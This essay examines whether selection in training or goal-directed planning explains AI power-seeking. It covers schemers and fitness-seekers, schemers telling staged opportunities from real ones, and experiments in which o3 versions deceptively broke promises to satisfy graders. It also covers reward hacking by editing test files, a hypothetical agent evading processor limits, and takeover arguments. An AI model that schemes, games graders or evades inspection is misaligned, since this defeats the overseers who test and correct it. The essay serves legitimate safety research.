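Mallen and Shlegeris place power at two points on the graph. Long-term power comes after selection, since an agent might gain it by being deployed. But gathering resources can come before selection. If an agent gets higher rewards on coding tasks when it first secures more computing time, training may strengthen a tendency to gather resources for their own sake. This would be selection for power in Sober's sense, as with the parcel carrier that grew because its size won it lower rents. This tendency alone would not maximise reward, since the agent would also have to do something useful with the resources.

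### Different motives behind the same behaviour

Three kinds of motivation could earn the maximum reward in this model. Fitness-seekers want, for its own sake, to be selected or to get something that is a close cause of selection. Examples are a reward-seeker and a system that wants to be deployed. Schemers want something that selection would help them get, such as a world full of paperclips. The third kind is a mixture of narrow motives, which Mallen and Shlegeris call a kludge. Such a system might want to pass tests when there are tests and to please users when there are users, without caring about anything beyond the current task.

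In training, an ideal version of each would write the same code and get the same reward, so the reward can't favour one over the other. A schemer's wish for paperclips would come along with the behaviour that earns reward, as green came along with small size in Sober's toy.

One way to reveal the difference is an "honest test". Developers credibly offer the system a very high reward for doing something harmful or useless, and mean it. A reward-seeker takes the offer, even if it knows that the developers will then try to train this tendency away. A system that wants to be deployed has a reason to refuse, and so does a schemer. The systems could also behave very differently after deployment:

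| Motive | Likely behaviour in deployment |
|---|---|
| Wants reward | Acts much as it did in training, but may take control of its own scoring if it can |
| Wants to be deployed | Avoids anything that might make developers withdraw it |
| Wants a distant goal (schemer) | Seeks lasting power when it thinks it can succeed |
| Mixture of narrow motives | Depends on which motives the new situation brings out |

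Only the schemer has a clear reason to want power over the long term. Whether a reward-seeker would try to take power depends partly on how long it has to earn its reward, according to *Fitness-Seekers*, a post from Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation where Shlegeris works. A system rewarded after one small task probably has no time to disempower anyone, but if a year of deployment counts towards a single reward, seizing control could be the best way to get a high one. A system that cares only about the reward for its next action would be safer still, because it could hardly take over the world in one action.

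Selection can therefore produce an agent that has a goal but doesn't seek much power. Mallen and Shlegeris think fitness-seekers are in a sense more controllable than schemers, since fitness-seekers seem fairly likely to keep doing whatever the people around them reward.

### When developers choose among trained models

Companies test the models they train, discard or retrain those that behave badly, and deploy the rest. In the behavioral selection model, this adds a second kind of selection, because a system has to satisfy the people who inspect it as well as earn a high reward.

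Inspection should make obvious reward-seekers less likely to be selected. A system that cheats whenever cheating would increase its reward will eventually do so where someone can see it. Redwood Research thinks developers would quite likely notice something wrong with a reward-seeking system before it became dangerous, even if they could not identify its exact goal.

If developers train the system against the test that exposed it, they may get a system that no longer wants to cheat, but they may instead get a reward-seeker that no longer trusts such tests, a system that will give up reward in order to be deployed, or a schemer. Müller and colleagues made a similar point about clean-ups that remove the easily detected copies of a program and leave the others to multiply. Developers can avoid this by keeping some tests out of training, but if every new version fails those tests, they will have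 no product to sell while their competitors have one.

The severity of this problem depends on how good the inspections are. Schemers are also handicapped by having to tell real opportunities to seize power from staged ones. A schemer that mistakes a test for a real opportunity gives itself away, and developers can then retrain or discard it.

### The Price equation in training

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) measures selection inside training directly. It treats each pair of a prompt and a possible answer as a member of a population. Training makes some answers more likely and others less so, which changes how common each trait is among them, and this change follows the Price equation. An answer's fitness is its probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The average fitness is 1, so the equation doesn't need to divide by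 it. If 20 per cent of a model's answers flatter the user and a training step makes each of those answers 10 per cent more likely, the covariance between fitness and flattery is 0.22 − 0.20 = 0.02, and flattery rises to 22 per cent. The transmission term is zero for traits like this one, because a flattering answer stays flattering however the model changes.

In a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, Soubki and colleagues gave some answers a trait that had no effect on reward. The trait spread during training when they made it more common among good answers and declined when they made it more common among bad ones. They call this trait hitchhiking.

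They then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included a suggested answer, but the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. Across versions of the experiment, the suggestion was right between 10 and 90 per cent of the time. Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. Sums of the covariances closely matched the measured changes.

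The arithmetic result is not a pure case of hitchhiking, because following suggestions could itself have raised the model's reward. A suggestion that is right half the time is more reliable than a guess among four options. Either way, training reinforced a habit that nobody had asked for. It could likewise make plans that gather resources more common, if those plans tend to earn higher rewards.

### Do trained models come to care about their graders?

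*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested versions of OpenAI's model o3 for reward-seeking. In ordinary training, a model that aims to please its grader and a model that aims to do what people intend both do whatever the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the models' beliefs about the grader and watched whether their behaviour changed too.

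Højmark and colleagues did this by training the models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and style guides. One set implied that the grader rewarded one style of code and that users preferred another. A second set swapped the two preferences. They trained one copy of a model on each set and gave both copies the same programming tasks. If each copy wrote in the style that its documents linked to the grader, the model was following the grader's preference over the users'.

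The conflict between the grader's and users' preferences was important because a model might otherwise have adopted the grader's style to please users. In earlier trials, the documents described only one party's preference, and models often assumed that everyone else shared it.

To check the method, the researchers first applied it to models they had trained to please either graders, users or OpenAI's leadership. It usually identified which group a model had been trained to please. However, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers suspect that its training had not worked well.

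They then tested four versions of o3, saved at different points in a training run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. They trained each version on documents 36 separate times, once for each combination of three coding-style features, six pairs of authorities and two ways of assigning the preferences. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions followed the grader's preferences more on average. Their choices between users, OpenAI's leadership and European law changed much less. This difference is evidence against the simplest alternative explanation, that later versions were just better at learning from the documents.

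A further experiment was about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would never use a certain file-editing tool, but needed the tool to finish its task. Some copies had learned that the grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and others had learned the reverse. They broke the promise this often:

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewarded finishing | Believed the grader rewarded honesty |
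|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late version had broken its promise close to 87 per cent of the time even before it saw any documents, so learning that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behaviour most. In one case the late version recalled that the leadership regarded broken promises as failures, reasoned that the grader would still fail it if the tests failed, and decided to make the promise and break it. A second task, in which the model could falsify a report, produced a similar pattern.

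Reward hacking also seems to make models more responsive to graders' preferences. Redwood Research had trained two models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, on coding tasks that they could pass by changing the test files. On a set of short Python tasks, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5. The documents did not mention the tricks these models had learned, so the training had apparently taught them something broader.

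These experiments are good evidence that training can produce behaviour that depends on beliefs about the selection process. They are much weaker evidence about power, since a model that changes its quotation marks to get a higher score from a grader gains no control over anyone. The method also can't distinguish a model that wants reward for its own sake from a schemer that wants reward because it leads to deployment. Højmark and colleagues note that their evidence for a rise during training comes from a single run of one model, and that most of their tasks were short and simple.

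In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not reproduce the result. This agrees with Alparslan and colleagues, who found less reasoning about things like avoiding shutdown at the end of Olmo's training than near the start. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a null result could mean either that a model doesn't seek reward or that the documents didn't work properly. Another possibility is that o3's training produced something that Olmo's did not.

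### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

A system can earn high rewards by learning a separate trick for each kind of task or by working out what the grader will score highly each time. The variety of its training may affect which it learns.

Suppose a training run has 1,000 rounds. If every round uses the same kind of task, training can reinforce a trick specific to that task up to 1,000 times. If the rounds are split equally among 100 kinds of task, training can reinforce each such trick at most 10 times. Working out what the grader rewards could still help in every round.

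In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research developed Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They tested it on several training setups and models. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

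A simpler mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, a forum post from March 2026, leads to the same prediction. In that model, reasoning about reward can come to dominate even if it is very rare at first, as long as training is varied enough. Each tenfold drop in its initial frequency multiplies the variety needed by roughly the same factor.

But the prediction also applies to habits other than reward-seeking. In a comment on *Physics of RL*, a reader pointed out that arithmetic also works across many environments and has nothing to do with seeking reward. The same is true of following instructions carefully. Varied training should favour all these habits over narrow tricks, but it should favour reward-seeking over following instructions only where the grader rewards something other than what the instructions ask for. The o3 results don't settle whether more varied training favours reward-seeking,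 because they compare earlier and later versions from one run, not runs with more and less varied tasks.

### Why the fittest motive may not win

Mallen and Shlegeris compare their model to how a person should revise beliefs given new evidence. Reward is like the evidence, but the result also depends on how likely each motivation was to begin with. They use "implicit priors" to mean everything besides selection by behaviour that makes one motivation more likely than another.

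The most obvious of these is what a model learned before reinforcement learning, mostly by imitating human text. Suppose each round of training multiplies the odds of two behaviours by 1.1. After 50 rounds, a behaviour that started out in 10 per cent of attempts will be in about 93 per cent, while one that started out in 0.01 per cent will be in only about 1 per cent. A behaviour that the model never tries gets no reward.

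*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that starting points matter in practice. The developers of Beam, an AI model, used an approach from population genetics to predict whether training would amplify or suppress a given misbehaviour. They combined how common the behaviour was before reinforcement learning with its advantage under the reward. They also fitted a related equation for the reward itself to one run and used it to predict the gains in 318 runs, with a correlation of 0.79.

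*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports experiments with a simple game in which a familiar key usually works, but the player should sometimes switch to a hammer. When switching made up 1 in 23 decisions in the text the models had learned from, they learned to switch in 9 of 10 runs with small groups of attempts. When switching was rarer, reinforcement learning strengthened the models' existing preference for the key and made them worse at the game. But a model could sometimes learn to use the hammer in a situation where it had never tried it. In one run, the probability of switching under one such rule rose by 93 percentage points.

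A motive to seek reward or power could therefore stay rare because the model hardly ever acts on it in training. Mallen and Shlegeris think this is why many current models finish training without some kinds of reward hacking. The forum post *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* concludes that developers should pay attention to which motives a model tries out, since the reward can act only on those. Motives to seek reward or power may still become more common as companies do more reinforcement learning, because a small advantage has longer to build up.

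Other priors affect whether we should expect fitness-seekers or schemers. The best-known argument for expecting schemers is a counting argument. Almost any long-term goal would make a capable system want to be deployed, and there are vastly more such goals than ways of caring about reward or deployment for its own sake. If training picked at random from the motives that earn the maximum reward, it would nearly always produce a schemer.

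Critics deny that training picks at random. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected in 2024 that similar reasoning would imply that neural networks could never learn anything general. Most networks that fit a set of training examples perfectly would give wrong answers on new examples, yet trained networks often do well on them. Thorstad's objection to counting outcomes applies here too. Schemers far outnumber fitness-seekers if we count every distant goal separately, but not if we count "behave well now and gain power later" as a single motive. Still, the argument does show that a high reward can't rule out any particular long-term goal.

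There are also reasons to expect fitness-seekers instead. A schemer takes longer than a reward-seeker because it has to work out that reward will help it reach its real goal. It also has to be ready to stop seeking reward when that no longer helps. Redwood Research suggests that if this situation never comes up in training, the computations that handle it may degrade, leaving a system that just wants reward. A system with a mixture of narrow motives could be faster than either, because simple habits need little reasoning, but it does badly on tasks unlike any it has met.

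The developers' intended motives have some advantages too. Developers describe them at length in material the model learns from, so they may be among the first motives it acts on. They can also survive some flaws in the reward. For example, a system that mostly wants to follow instructions might have a separate habit of passing faulty tests. The habit would earn the rewards that following instructions misses, so training would be unlikely to replace the main motive.

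The order of events in training also matters. If a grader catches a model cheating a few times early on, the model may stop cheating and never discover a subtler trick that the grader would have missed. Mallen and Shlegeris accept that their theoretical model won't help much in predicting a system's motivations if early accidents like this largely determine them.

Mallen has since called reflection the model's most important omission. A capable system might think about its own values and change them, and Mallen suspects this could be the main cause of what AI systems want. The original post also mentions changes that pass between copies of a system. If every copy can read and write to a shared memory, notes that spread through it could alter how all of them behave, as accepted cheats did among Vaid's agents, without any change to the system's parameters. Mallen expects such cultural processes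 to explain much of what AI systems want once the systems can work for long periods without losing track of what they are doing. If reflection or ideas from other copies led a system to seek power, its goals would still explain its actions, but its training rewards might explain little about why it had those goals.

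## How to tell which explanation is right

An AI system might gather resources because it has a plan for them, or just because training rewarded earlier attempts in which it gathered them. If it plans to use them for a goal that training strengthened, both explanations are partly right. We therefore need to know when the two explanations compete before we look for evidence that favours one.

### Whether selection can explain what one individual is like

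Sober compared natural selection to a school's admission rule, which explains who is in the room but not how any child learned to read. The philosopher Karen Neander answered that a school filters children once, while natural selection acts repeatedly on its own results. Suppose a new kind of eye needs two genetic changes, and the second occurs in one birth in a million. If one newborn in each generation has the first change, the chance that any newborn has both is one in a million per generation. If selection spreads the first change until a million newborns in each generation have it, that chance rises to 63 per cent. On Neander's view, repeated selection therefore helps explain why individual animals have the traits they do.

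Sober replied that this still doesn't explain why a particular animal has the trait rather than lacking it. Birch reconstructs the argument with a small family tree, in which an organism with trait G leaves two offspring and an organism with trait B leaves none. If selection had favoured B instead, the first organism would have left either no offspring or offspring that still inherited G. Either way, those same offspring would not have had B, so Sober inferred that selection doesn't explain why they have G rather than B.

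Birch accepts what Sober says about the offspring but rejects the inference. The inference relies on the assumption that a cause can explain why one thing happened rather than another only if changing the cause would have made the other thing happen. Birch's counterexample is a traveller who can't get from London to Paris because there are leaves on the line in London and the train drivers in Paris are on strike. Neither clearing the leaves nor ending the strike would alone have got the traveller to Paris. Both facts obviously help explain why the traveller is still in London, but Sober's test would rule them both out as explanations.

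The test fails in biology too. A dark moth might inherit its colour in a place where pale moths always die before breeding. If its parents had been pale, they would have died before breeding, so this moth would not have existed and would not have been pale. The test then implies that the parents' genes are irrelevant to the moth's colour, which is absurd.

Birch prefers a method from the philosopher Michael Strevens. To explain why an insect looks like a stick rather than a leaf, we imagine the most plausible history in which it looks like a leaf, and ask what would have to be different. The mutations would have to be different, and so would selection, because under the actual conditions the insect's half-leaf ancestors would have died out. Selection therefore belongs in the explanation. The method gives this result only when unfit intermediate forms separate the actual trait from the alternative.

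Helgeson objects that Birch still needs a way to tell whether the leaf-like insect in the imagined history is the same individual as the actual insect. This is easy within one lifetime. If Helgeson took the subway to work and arrived at 9:00, but would have arrived at 9:30 on foot, the imagined walker is clearly Helgeson, because both versions of the morning continue the same life. Nothing connects the two insects in that way after generations of different selection. Helgeson also suggests that many of Sober's critics, though not Birch, may be asking why an animal has a trait at all, without comparing it to that same animal lacking the trait. If so, they and Sober are answering different questions and could both be right.

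Birch's examples show that Sober's test is too strict, but Helgeson's objection leaves the insect case unsettled. AI training is an easier case because the same model lasts throughout. We can ask what this model would have been like under a different reward, just as we can ask when Helgeson would have arrived on foot. Selection among the computations inside a model can therefore explain why that model has a certain goal. Selection among finished models works more like the school's rule. If a company trains ten models and releases the only one that saves electricity, its choice explains why customers have a model that saves electricity, but not how that model came to do so.

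### When the two explanations conflict

The two explanations support each other when selection explains why an agent has a goal and that goal explains what the agent does. For example, training gives a model the goal of getting a high score, and the model edits a test file to get one.

Risjord's *No Strings Attached* (1999) argues that explaining a practice by its hidden benefits only appears to conflict with explaining it by people's reasons. Two explanations conflict if their answers are incompatible, or if the questions they answer rest on incompatible assumptions. Suppose some branches of a parcel carrier hold a weekly dinner because their managers enjoy it, and these branches outlast others because their drivers stay longer. The managers' enjoyment and the survival of such branches can both help explain why a branch holds dinners rather than not.

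The explanations conflict when they imply different things about what would have happened in other circumstances. One historian might say that a carrier bought a depot because its managers believed this would ruin a rival. Another might say that the carrier always bought the nearest available site and would have bought this one whatever its managers believed. If the managers had learned beforehand that the rival was already bankrupt, the first historian would expect them not to buy the depot, and the second would expect them to buy it anyway.

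One reply to Kumar in *Intelligence or Evolution?* describes a less clear conflict, in which some people want an outcome, others try to prevent it, and it happens. We could credit the winners' intelligence or an impersonal force that favoured them. Kumar wondered whether the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit, could help. Each contributor's share is the average amount it adds across every order in which the contributors could join.

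Suppose the outcome has a 40 per cent chance if people work for it in an unfavourable environment, and an 80 per cent chance if the environment favours it but nobody works for it. With both, the chance is 90 per cent, and with neither it is zero. Effort adds 40 percentage points if we count it first and 10 if we count it second, so its average share is 25 points. The environment adds 80 or 50, so its average share is 65. For a single historical event, though, we rarely know these probabilities.

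A case that fits both readings equally well is evidence for neither, so it would be a mistake to conclude in favor of evolution if most cases turned out to fit both, as Kumar was also tempted to do. A more useful suggestion in the same discussion is to check whether a group consistently gets whatever it wants by anticipating its opponents. This requires evidence from many occasions, which is easier to collect for an AI agent than for a war or a revolution.

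### Five tests on one agent

In a hypothetical case, a railway company's AI agent works out the next day's timetable every night on shared computers. The job needs 40 processors, but the agent books 60 and keeps the extra 20 until morning.

Perhaps this is a habit that training strengthened because attempts with spare processors failed less often. Perhaps the agent keeps the processors for the sake of some goal, such as finishing on time or staying in service. The goal could itself be a product of selection, or the company could have stated it in the agent's instructions. Five tests would help to tell these possibilities apart:

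| Test | Habit from selection | Goal from selection | Goal from instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse bookings above 40 | Repeats the request or makes do | Looks for another way | Looks for another way |
| Develop new versions without selecting for results | Hoarding stays rare | Hoarding stays rare | Hoarding appears anyway |
| Change what the agent believes spare processors do | Little change | Hoarding changes | Hoarding changes |
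| Look for discarded versions | Those that hoarded less did worse | Those with other goals did worse | No such pattern |
| Watch it before any feedback | Hoarding is rare at first | May hoard at once | May hoard at once |

The quickest test is to block the agent's usual way of getting resources. If the booking system refuses more than 40 processors per job, an agent that wants 60 might split the timetable into two jobs of 30, ask an operator for an exemption, or keep finished jobs open so that they don't release their processors. If it never did these things in training, a simple habit is a poor explanation. The result is less informative if the agent gives up, because it may have had only a habit, but it may also have decided that the extra processors weren't worth the effort, or noticed that someone was watching.

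Testing for selection by removing rivals and copying takes more care. If the company stops making new versions and the agent still books 60 processors, selection could still be the origin of the behaviour, just as a dark moth stays dark after its predators leave. The company would need to rerun the agent's development under different conditions. It could start two groups, each with 100 versions, 10 of which hoard processors. In each round, it would keep and copy half of each group. In the first group, it would choose the half that produced the best timetables, and in the second, a random half. If hoarders reach 80 in the first group and stay near 10 in the second, and repeat experiments give the same result, selection made hoarding common. The result would not show whether the hoarders were acting on a plan.

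The other jobs on the shared computers should keep running during this experiment. An agent that books extra processors in case another job takes them would have no reason to do so if no other jobs were running. It would then stop hoarding because its plan had changed, and someone might wrongly conclude that competition between versions had sustained the habit.

A planner acts on what it believes its actions will do, while selection depends on what they actually do. Changing the agent's beliefs without changing the payoffs should therefore show which explanation is right. The company could teach one copy of the agent that timetables often fail without spare processors, and another that spare processors make no difference. If the first copy hoards much more than the second, the agent is probably hoarding because it expects spare processors to help.

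The early trials by Højmark and colleagues changed beliefs about only one party's preferences, and they show how easily such a test can mislead. A model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured a certain style of code. It concluded that the leadership must want to obey the law, and adopted the style. Its behaviour therefore did not reveal whom it was trying to please.

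The railway company would face the same problem. Suppose it taught the agent only that agents with spare processors stay in service longer, and the agent then hoarded more. The agent might want to stay in service, or it might have inferred that the company keeps such agents because they produce better timetables, and be hoarding to improve the timetable. To tell these goals apart, the company could teach one copy of the agent that spare processors improve the timetable but shorten an agent's service, and teach another copy the reverse. The first copy will hoard more if the agent cares about the timetable, and the second will hoard more if it cares about staying in service.

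Højmark and colleagues changed beliefs through further training, because a model may disbelieve an implausible claim in its instructions or recognise a test. They also left descriptions of how AI models behave out of the training documents, since a model might simply imitate them. The documents still had side effects. In the experiment on broken promises, both sets made the early version of o3 more honest, perhaps because they all drew attention to honesty. It is therefore safer to compare two copies with opposite beliefs than to compare a changed copy with the original.

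The size of a change can mislead as well, because an agent that already hoards on 98 per cent of nights can't hoard much more often. Højmark and colleagues therefore compared odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A rise from 50 to 60 per cent multiplies the odds by 1.5, as does a rise from 90 to about 93 per cent. If nothing changes, the agent may be acting only from habit, or it may have failed to connect its new belief with the task. In early experiments, models could often answer direct questions about what they had learned but didn't use it in their work.

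Discarded versions provide evidence about past selection. Suppose the company has records of 200 versions of the agent, and it kept 50 per cent of those that hoarded (40 of 80) but only 10 per cent of those that did not (12 of 120). This suggests selection, but the hoarding versions may also have been newer and made fewer mistakes. The company could check by giving some discarded versions 20 spare processors and seeing whether their timetables improve. If they don't, selection may have favoured another trait that the hoarding versions shared.

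If the company finds no discarded versions, the behaviour may have come from a plan that worked the first time, or someone may have deleted the records. Finding failures doesn't rule out planning either, because planners can fail and a company may keep only those whose plans succeed. Commenters on Kumar's post also warned about hindsight, because people are good at giving rational explanations for behaviour that wasn't rational. A study limited to successful agents would make this mistake easier, since it would leave out the similar plans that failed.

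The remaining test is whether hoarding began before any feedback could have rewarded it. A single early case isn't enough, because every selected behaviour has to occur once before selection can favour it. But suppose the company moves 100 copies of the agent to a new computer system and tells half of them that a power cut is likely. If 45 of those 50 reserve spare processors on the first night and only 2 of the others do, chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The agent could still be following an older habit, since training may have rewarded it for keeping spare memory before a power cut, so a convincing test needs a situation unlike any the agent has met.

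Both explanations can be right. If the agent finds new routes to spare processors and responds to its beliefs about them, and versions with other goals did worse, then selection probably produced a goal that the agent is acting on. If the agent fails every test for planning and the company's records contain no sign of selection, the cause may be something ordinary, such as a default setting of 60.

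None of the five tests shows that the agent wants power. It might keep 20 spare processors only to protect the timetable. To test this, the company could promise to restart any failed job at once on other machines, and make sure the agent believed it. If the agent then released the processors, it had probably kept them to protect the timetable. If it still kept them, it would have some other reason, or a habit that no longer served any purpose.

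### Which process dominates in the long run

Even if we could explain everything today's agents do, we would not know whether planning or selection will matter more over centuries. In *Intelligence or Evolution?*, Kumar gives reasons for both answers. People very often bring things about by planning for them, and a capable enough rational agent would get what it wanted almost by definition. But this argument ignores competitors, and evolution explains much about which creatures and ideas are common now.

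Evolution will probably remain important only if the world continues to contain many agents with similar abilities and different goals. Kumar sees two ways to argue that the world will stay like this. One is to show that no agent will quickly become much more capable than the others. The other is to show that there is a limit to the long trend towards larger cooperating units, which has run from multicellular life through tribes and firms to civilisations.

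A commenter on the post thinks that evolution will stop mattering once superintelligent AI systems exist, because they will protect their goals from change. Computers already protect data with error-correcting codes, which use extra information to detect and repair damage. The simplest kind stores several copies of each bit and uses the value that most of them share. Suppose a system's goal takes up a billion bits, and each stored bit has a one in a million chance of flipping between checks. With one copy, about 1,000 bits will be wrong at the next check. With three copies, an error survives only if at least two copies of the same bit flip, so the chance of any uncorrected error is about 0.3 per cent. With five copies, it is about one in a hundred million.

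The commenter adds that a superintelligence would gain little from random changes, since it could design improvements faster than evolution could produce them. It would also have a reason to stop people from creating rival systems and to eliminate existing ones, unless they could cooperate. The commenter therefore considers "squashing evolution" a case of instrumental convergence, because it would be useful for almost any goal.

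If this worked, it would remove the variation that selection needs. Perfect copying alone wouldn't be enough, because two systems with different goals can each copy themselves perfectly while one spreads faster. The commenter expects a small number of superintelligences that might fight. If one of five won, its goal would have outlasted four others, even if each system had planned every move. Kumar asked for formal or empirical evidence that evolution would stop mattering, and the commenter answered with the reasoning about error correction and design. That reasoning makes accidental changes to stored goals look unlikely, but it doesn't show that one system could suppress all the others.

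Another commenter objected that error correction doesn't necessarily keep a system's goals stable when its way of reasoning changes. For example, the machine with the goal of counting the grains of sand on Boracay might keep exactly the same stored instructions, but as it learned more geology, it might start counting coral fragments as sand or stop counting the finest grains.

The first commenter replied that such changes are not random mutations. The system would itself face the problem of building an AI that shares its maker's goals, so it would have good reason to be careful. It would risk its goals only for a large gain in intelligence, and probably only a few times, if ever. It would also finish upgrading before it spread to other stars, so there would not be millions of systems with different goals.

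The objection shows that accurate copies may not preserve a goal, but selection doesn't necessarily explain the change. If every copy changes its mind in the same way after the same argument, reasoning explains the new goal. Selection matters if copies reach different conclusions and some of those conclusions help them spread. The reply is reassuring only if the copies are upgraded early and together, but copies on distant planets might keep learning separately for thousands of years.

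Remmelt Ellen, who writes about the limits of controlling AI, argues that selection would continue even inside a single superintelligence. Ellen considers a system that could maintain itself without people. Its parts would wear out, so it would need mines, refineries and factories to replace them. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. The system consists of many parts, which differ in their software and in the physical details of their hardware.
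2. These differences affect the world in countless ways, and some of the effects help the part that causes them to last or to spread.
3. Variants with such effects become more common, whether or not anyone designed them for that purpose.
4. To prevent this, a controller would have to detect, predict and correct the effects, but it can track only a tiny fraction of them.
5. Over time, selection favours whatever the controller misses, and the system changes its surroundings to suit machines at the expense of living things.

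On this view, majority voting solves only the easy part of the problem. A flipped bit is an error because it differs from a reference copy, but there is no reference copy for how a million interacting machines should affect a river or the air. Greater intelligence may not help either, because a more capable system also has more effects to track. Ellen compares the unnoticed variants to *Toxoplasma*, a single-celled parasite that makes rats approach the smell of cats, even though rats are far more capable than the parasite.

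Some readers doubted that a system under no threat would change through selection rather than its own decisions. One expected the effect of selection to be too small to measure before the sun explodes. Ellen expects selection to cause human extinction within hundreds of years at most, but leaves others to calculate the rates.

Steps 1 to 3 are plausible for a large, long-lasting system, since it would be surprising if no variant ever had an advantage. Step 4 is weaker, because a controller may not need to track every effect. If a variant gains 1 per cent on its rivals in each round of replacement, removing 1 per cent of its copies per round makes it slowly decline. The danger comes from variants that the controller can't recognise at all. Step 5 needs a further argument that these variants would be harmful. For example, selection might favour cooling fans that last longer without changing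 what the system as a whole tries to do.

Better evidence about four things would help settle which process will dominate. One is copying fidelity, which depends on how copies behave as well as on what they store. Researchers could let 1,000 copies of an agent learn from different jobs for a year, then offer them all the same choices. If the copies chose differently, identical stored goals would not have been enough to keep their behavior alike. Selection could build on those differences only if new copies inherited them.

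The number of independent actors also matters. A million copies that share a goal and act together count as one actor here, while two companies with different aims count as two. If only one actor remained, selection could continue only among its own parts, as Ellen describes.

The speed of feedback determines how much time anyone has to respond. A variant that starts as one in a million and gains 1 per cent per round on its rivals needs about 1,390 rounds to make up half the total. If the variant is software and a round takes a day, that is less than four years. If it is a feature of machines that last ten years each, it is about 14,000 years. A controller that inspects everything once a century could catch the machine feature long before it became common, but the software could spread entirely between inspections.

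The answer also depends on who controls reproduction. A superintelligence that had to approve every new copy and factory could reject variants it didn't want, as a breeder does, and its goals would then explain much of what became common. If its parts could order their own replacements, or if copies could start running on computers it never inspected, variants could spread without its approval. People could look for early signs of this today by counting the running copies of AI agents that nobody deliberately started.

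## Which arguments for AI catastrophe need AI systems with goals

Some researchers argue that AI could cause human extinction or leave people permanently powerless. Several of their arguments depend on the premise that some AI system aims at power, whether for its own sake or as a means to another goal, while others would hardly change without it. We can sort the arguments by removing this premise and checking whether the conclusion still follows. If it does, showing that AI systems don't seek power wouldn't refute the argument, but the argument isn't necessarily stronger, because it may rest on some other doubtful premise.

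### Takeover, scheming and evolution

In a 2021 report, Carlsmith set out the argument that AI systems might take over:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand how power works.
2. People will have strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that sometimes would but still look attractive to deploy.
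4. Some deployed systems will seek power and do enormous damage, perhaps more than a trillion dollars' worth.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. That would be an existential catastrophe.

If we remove the power-seeking from steps 3 and 4, there is none left to grow in step 5. AI systems could still make terrible mistakes, but they would not try to stop people from correcting them. This argument therefore needs AI systems with goals that power would help them achieve.

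The argument about schemers also needs AI systems with goals, because without some further goal a schemer has no reason to stop behaving well after training. Selection may explain how the schemer arose, but a schemer that somebody built on purpose would be just as dangerous.

Hendrycks's evolutionary argument is harder to classify. Its first steps don't need AI systems that aim at power, because a system that is hard to switch off can outlast its rivals even if it has no goals. But people can depend on such a system and still make the decisions, as a firm does when it can't get rid of its old payroll program but still chooses whom to pay. Dependence on AI systems becomes a catastrophe only if the systems stop serving people and nobody can replace them.

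This could happen in two ways. Selection might produce AI systems that deceive their owners and resist removal, in which case the later steps of the argument need AI systems with goals, though the earlier steps did not. Or managers might keep handing over decisions to AI systems because their rivals do, until people no longer decide anything important. The second version works without AI systems that have goals, but competition between firms then explains most of the outcome. Müller and colleagues' warning about self-copying programs also works without them, since such programs can do harm without having goals.

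### Critch's production web

The AI researcher Andrew Critch made an argument that does not depend on any particular agent's goals. His *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) tells several stories in which AI leads to human extinction without any single person, company or machine being the cause. Each story involves a robust agent-agnostic process, which tends to play out regardless of which agents carry out its steps.

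An everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because, if something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can lead at different times without changing where the group ends up. Changing the whole group's mind may even be easier than persuading one person alone not to go to the restaurant.

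Critch's main story is about a "production web" of automated companies:

1. Software companies sell an assistant that recommends profitable decisions. It works so well that managers let it run their staff directly.
2. Firms that don't automate fall behind, so firms in nearly every industry do.
3. Highly automated firms in materials, property, construction and utilities begin to trade mostly with one another. Once robotic factories join them, the group can operate without anything from outside firms.
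4. Software and robots replace nearly all the human workers, who receive generous retirement packages.
5. The firms sell people goods very cheaply, so it is hard to show in court that they harm consumers. They also stop using banks, which are too slow for them, and this leaves governments with few records to audit.
6. Even the firms' own directors can't tell whether the firms are serving people or merely appeasing them.
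7. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the firms too much to stop them. The firms gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't.

In a second version, companies automate engineering before management. In a third, banks automate to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports from the firms. But some countries relax their rules to attract the firms, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then have to relax their rules or lose influence. Each version ends the same way because slower, human-run operations keep losing business to faster ones.

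This is a selectional explanation in which the variants are ways of running a firm. Suppose firms that let software decide grow by 30 per cent a year, while firms that wait for human approval grow by 10 per cent. The first group's market share would rise from 10 per cent to about 94 per cent in 30 years, even if every manager wanted people to stay in charge.

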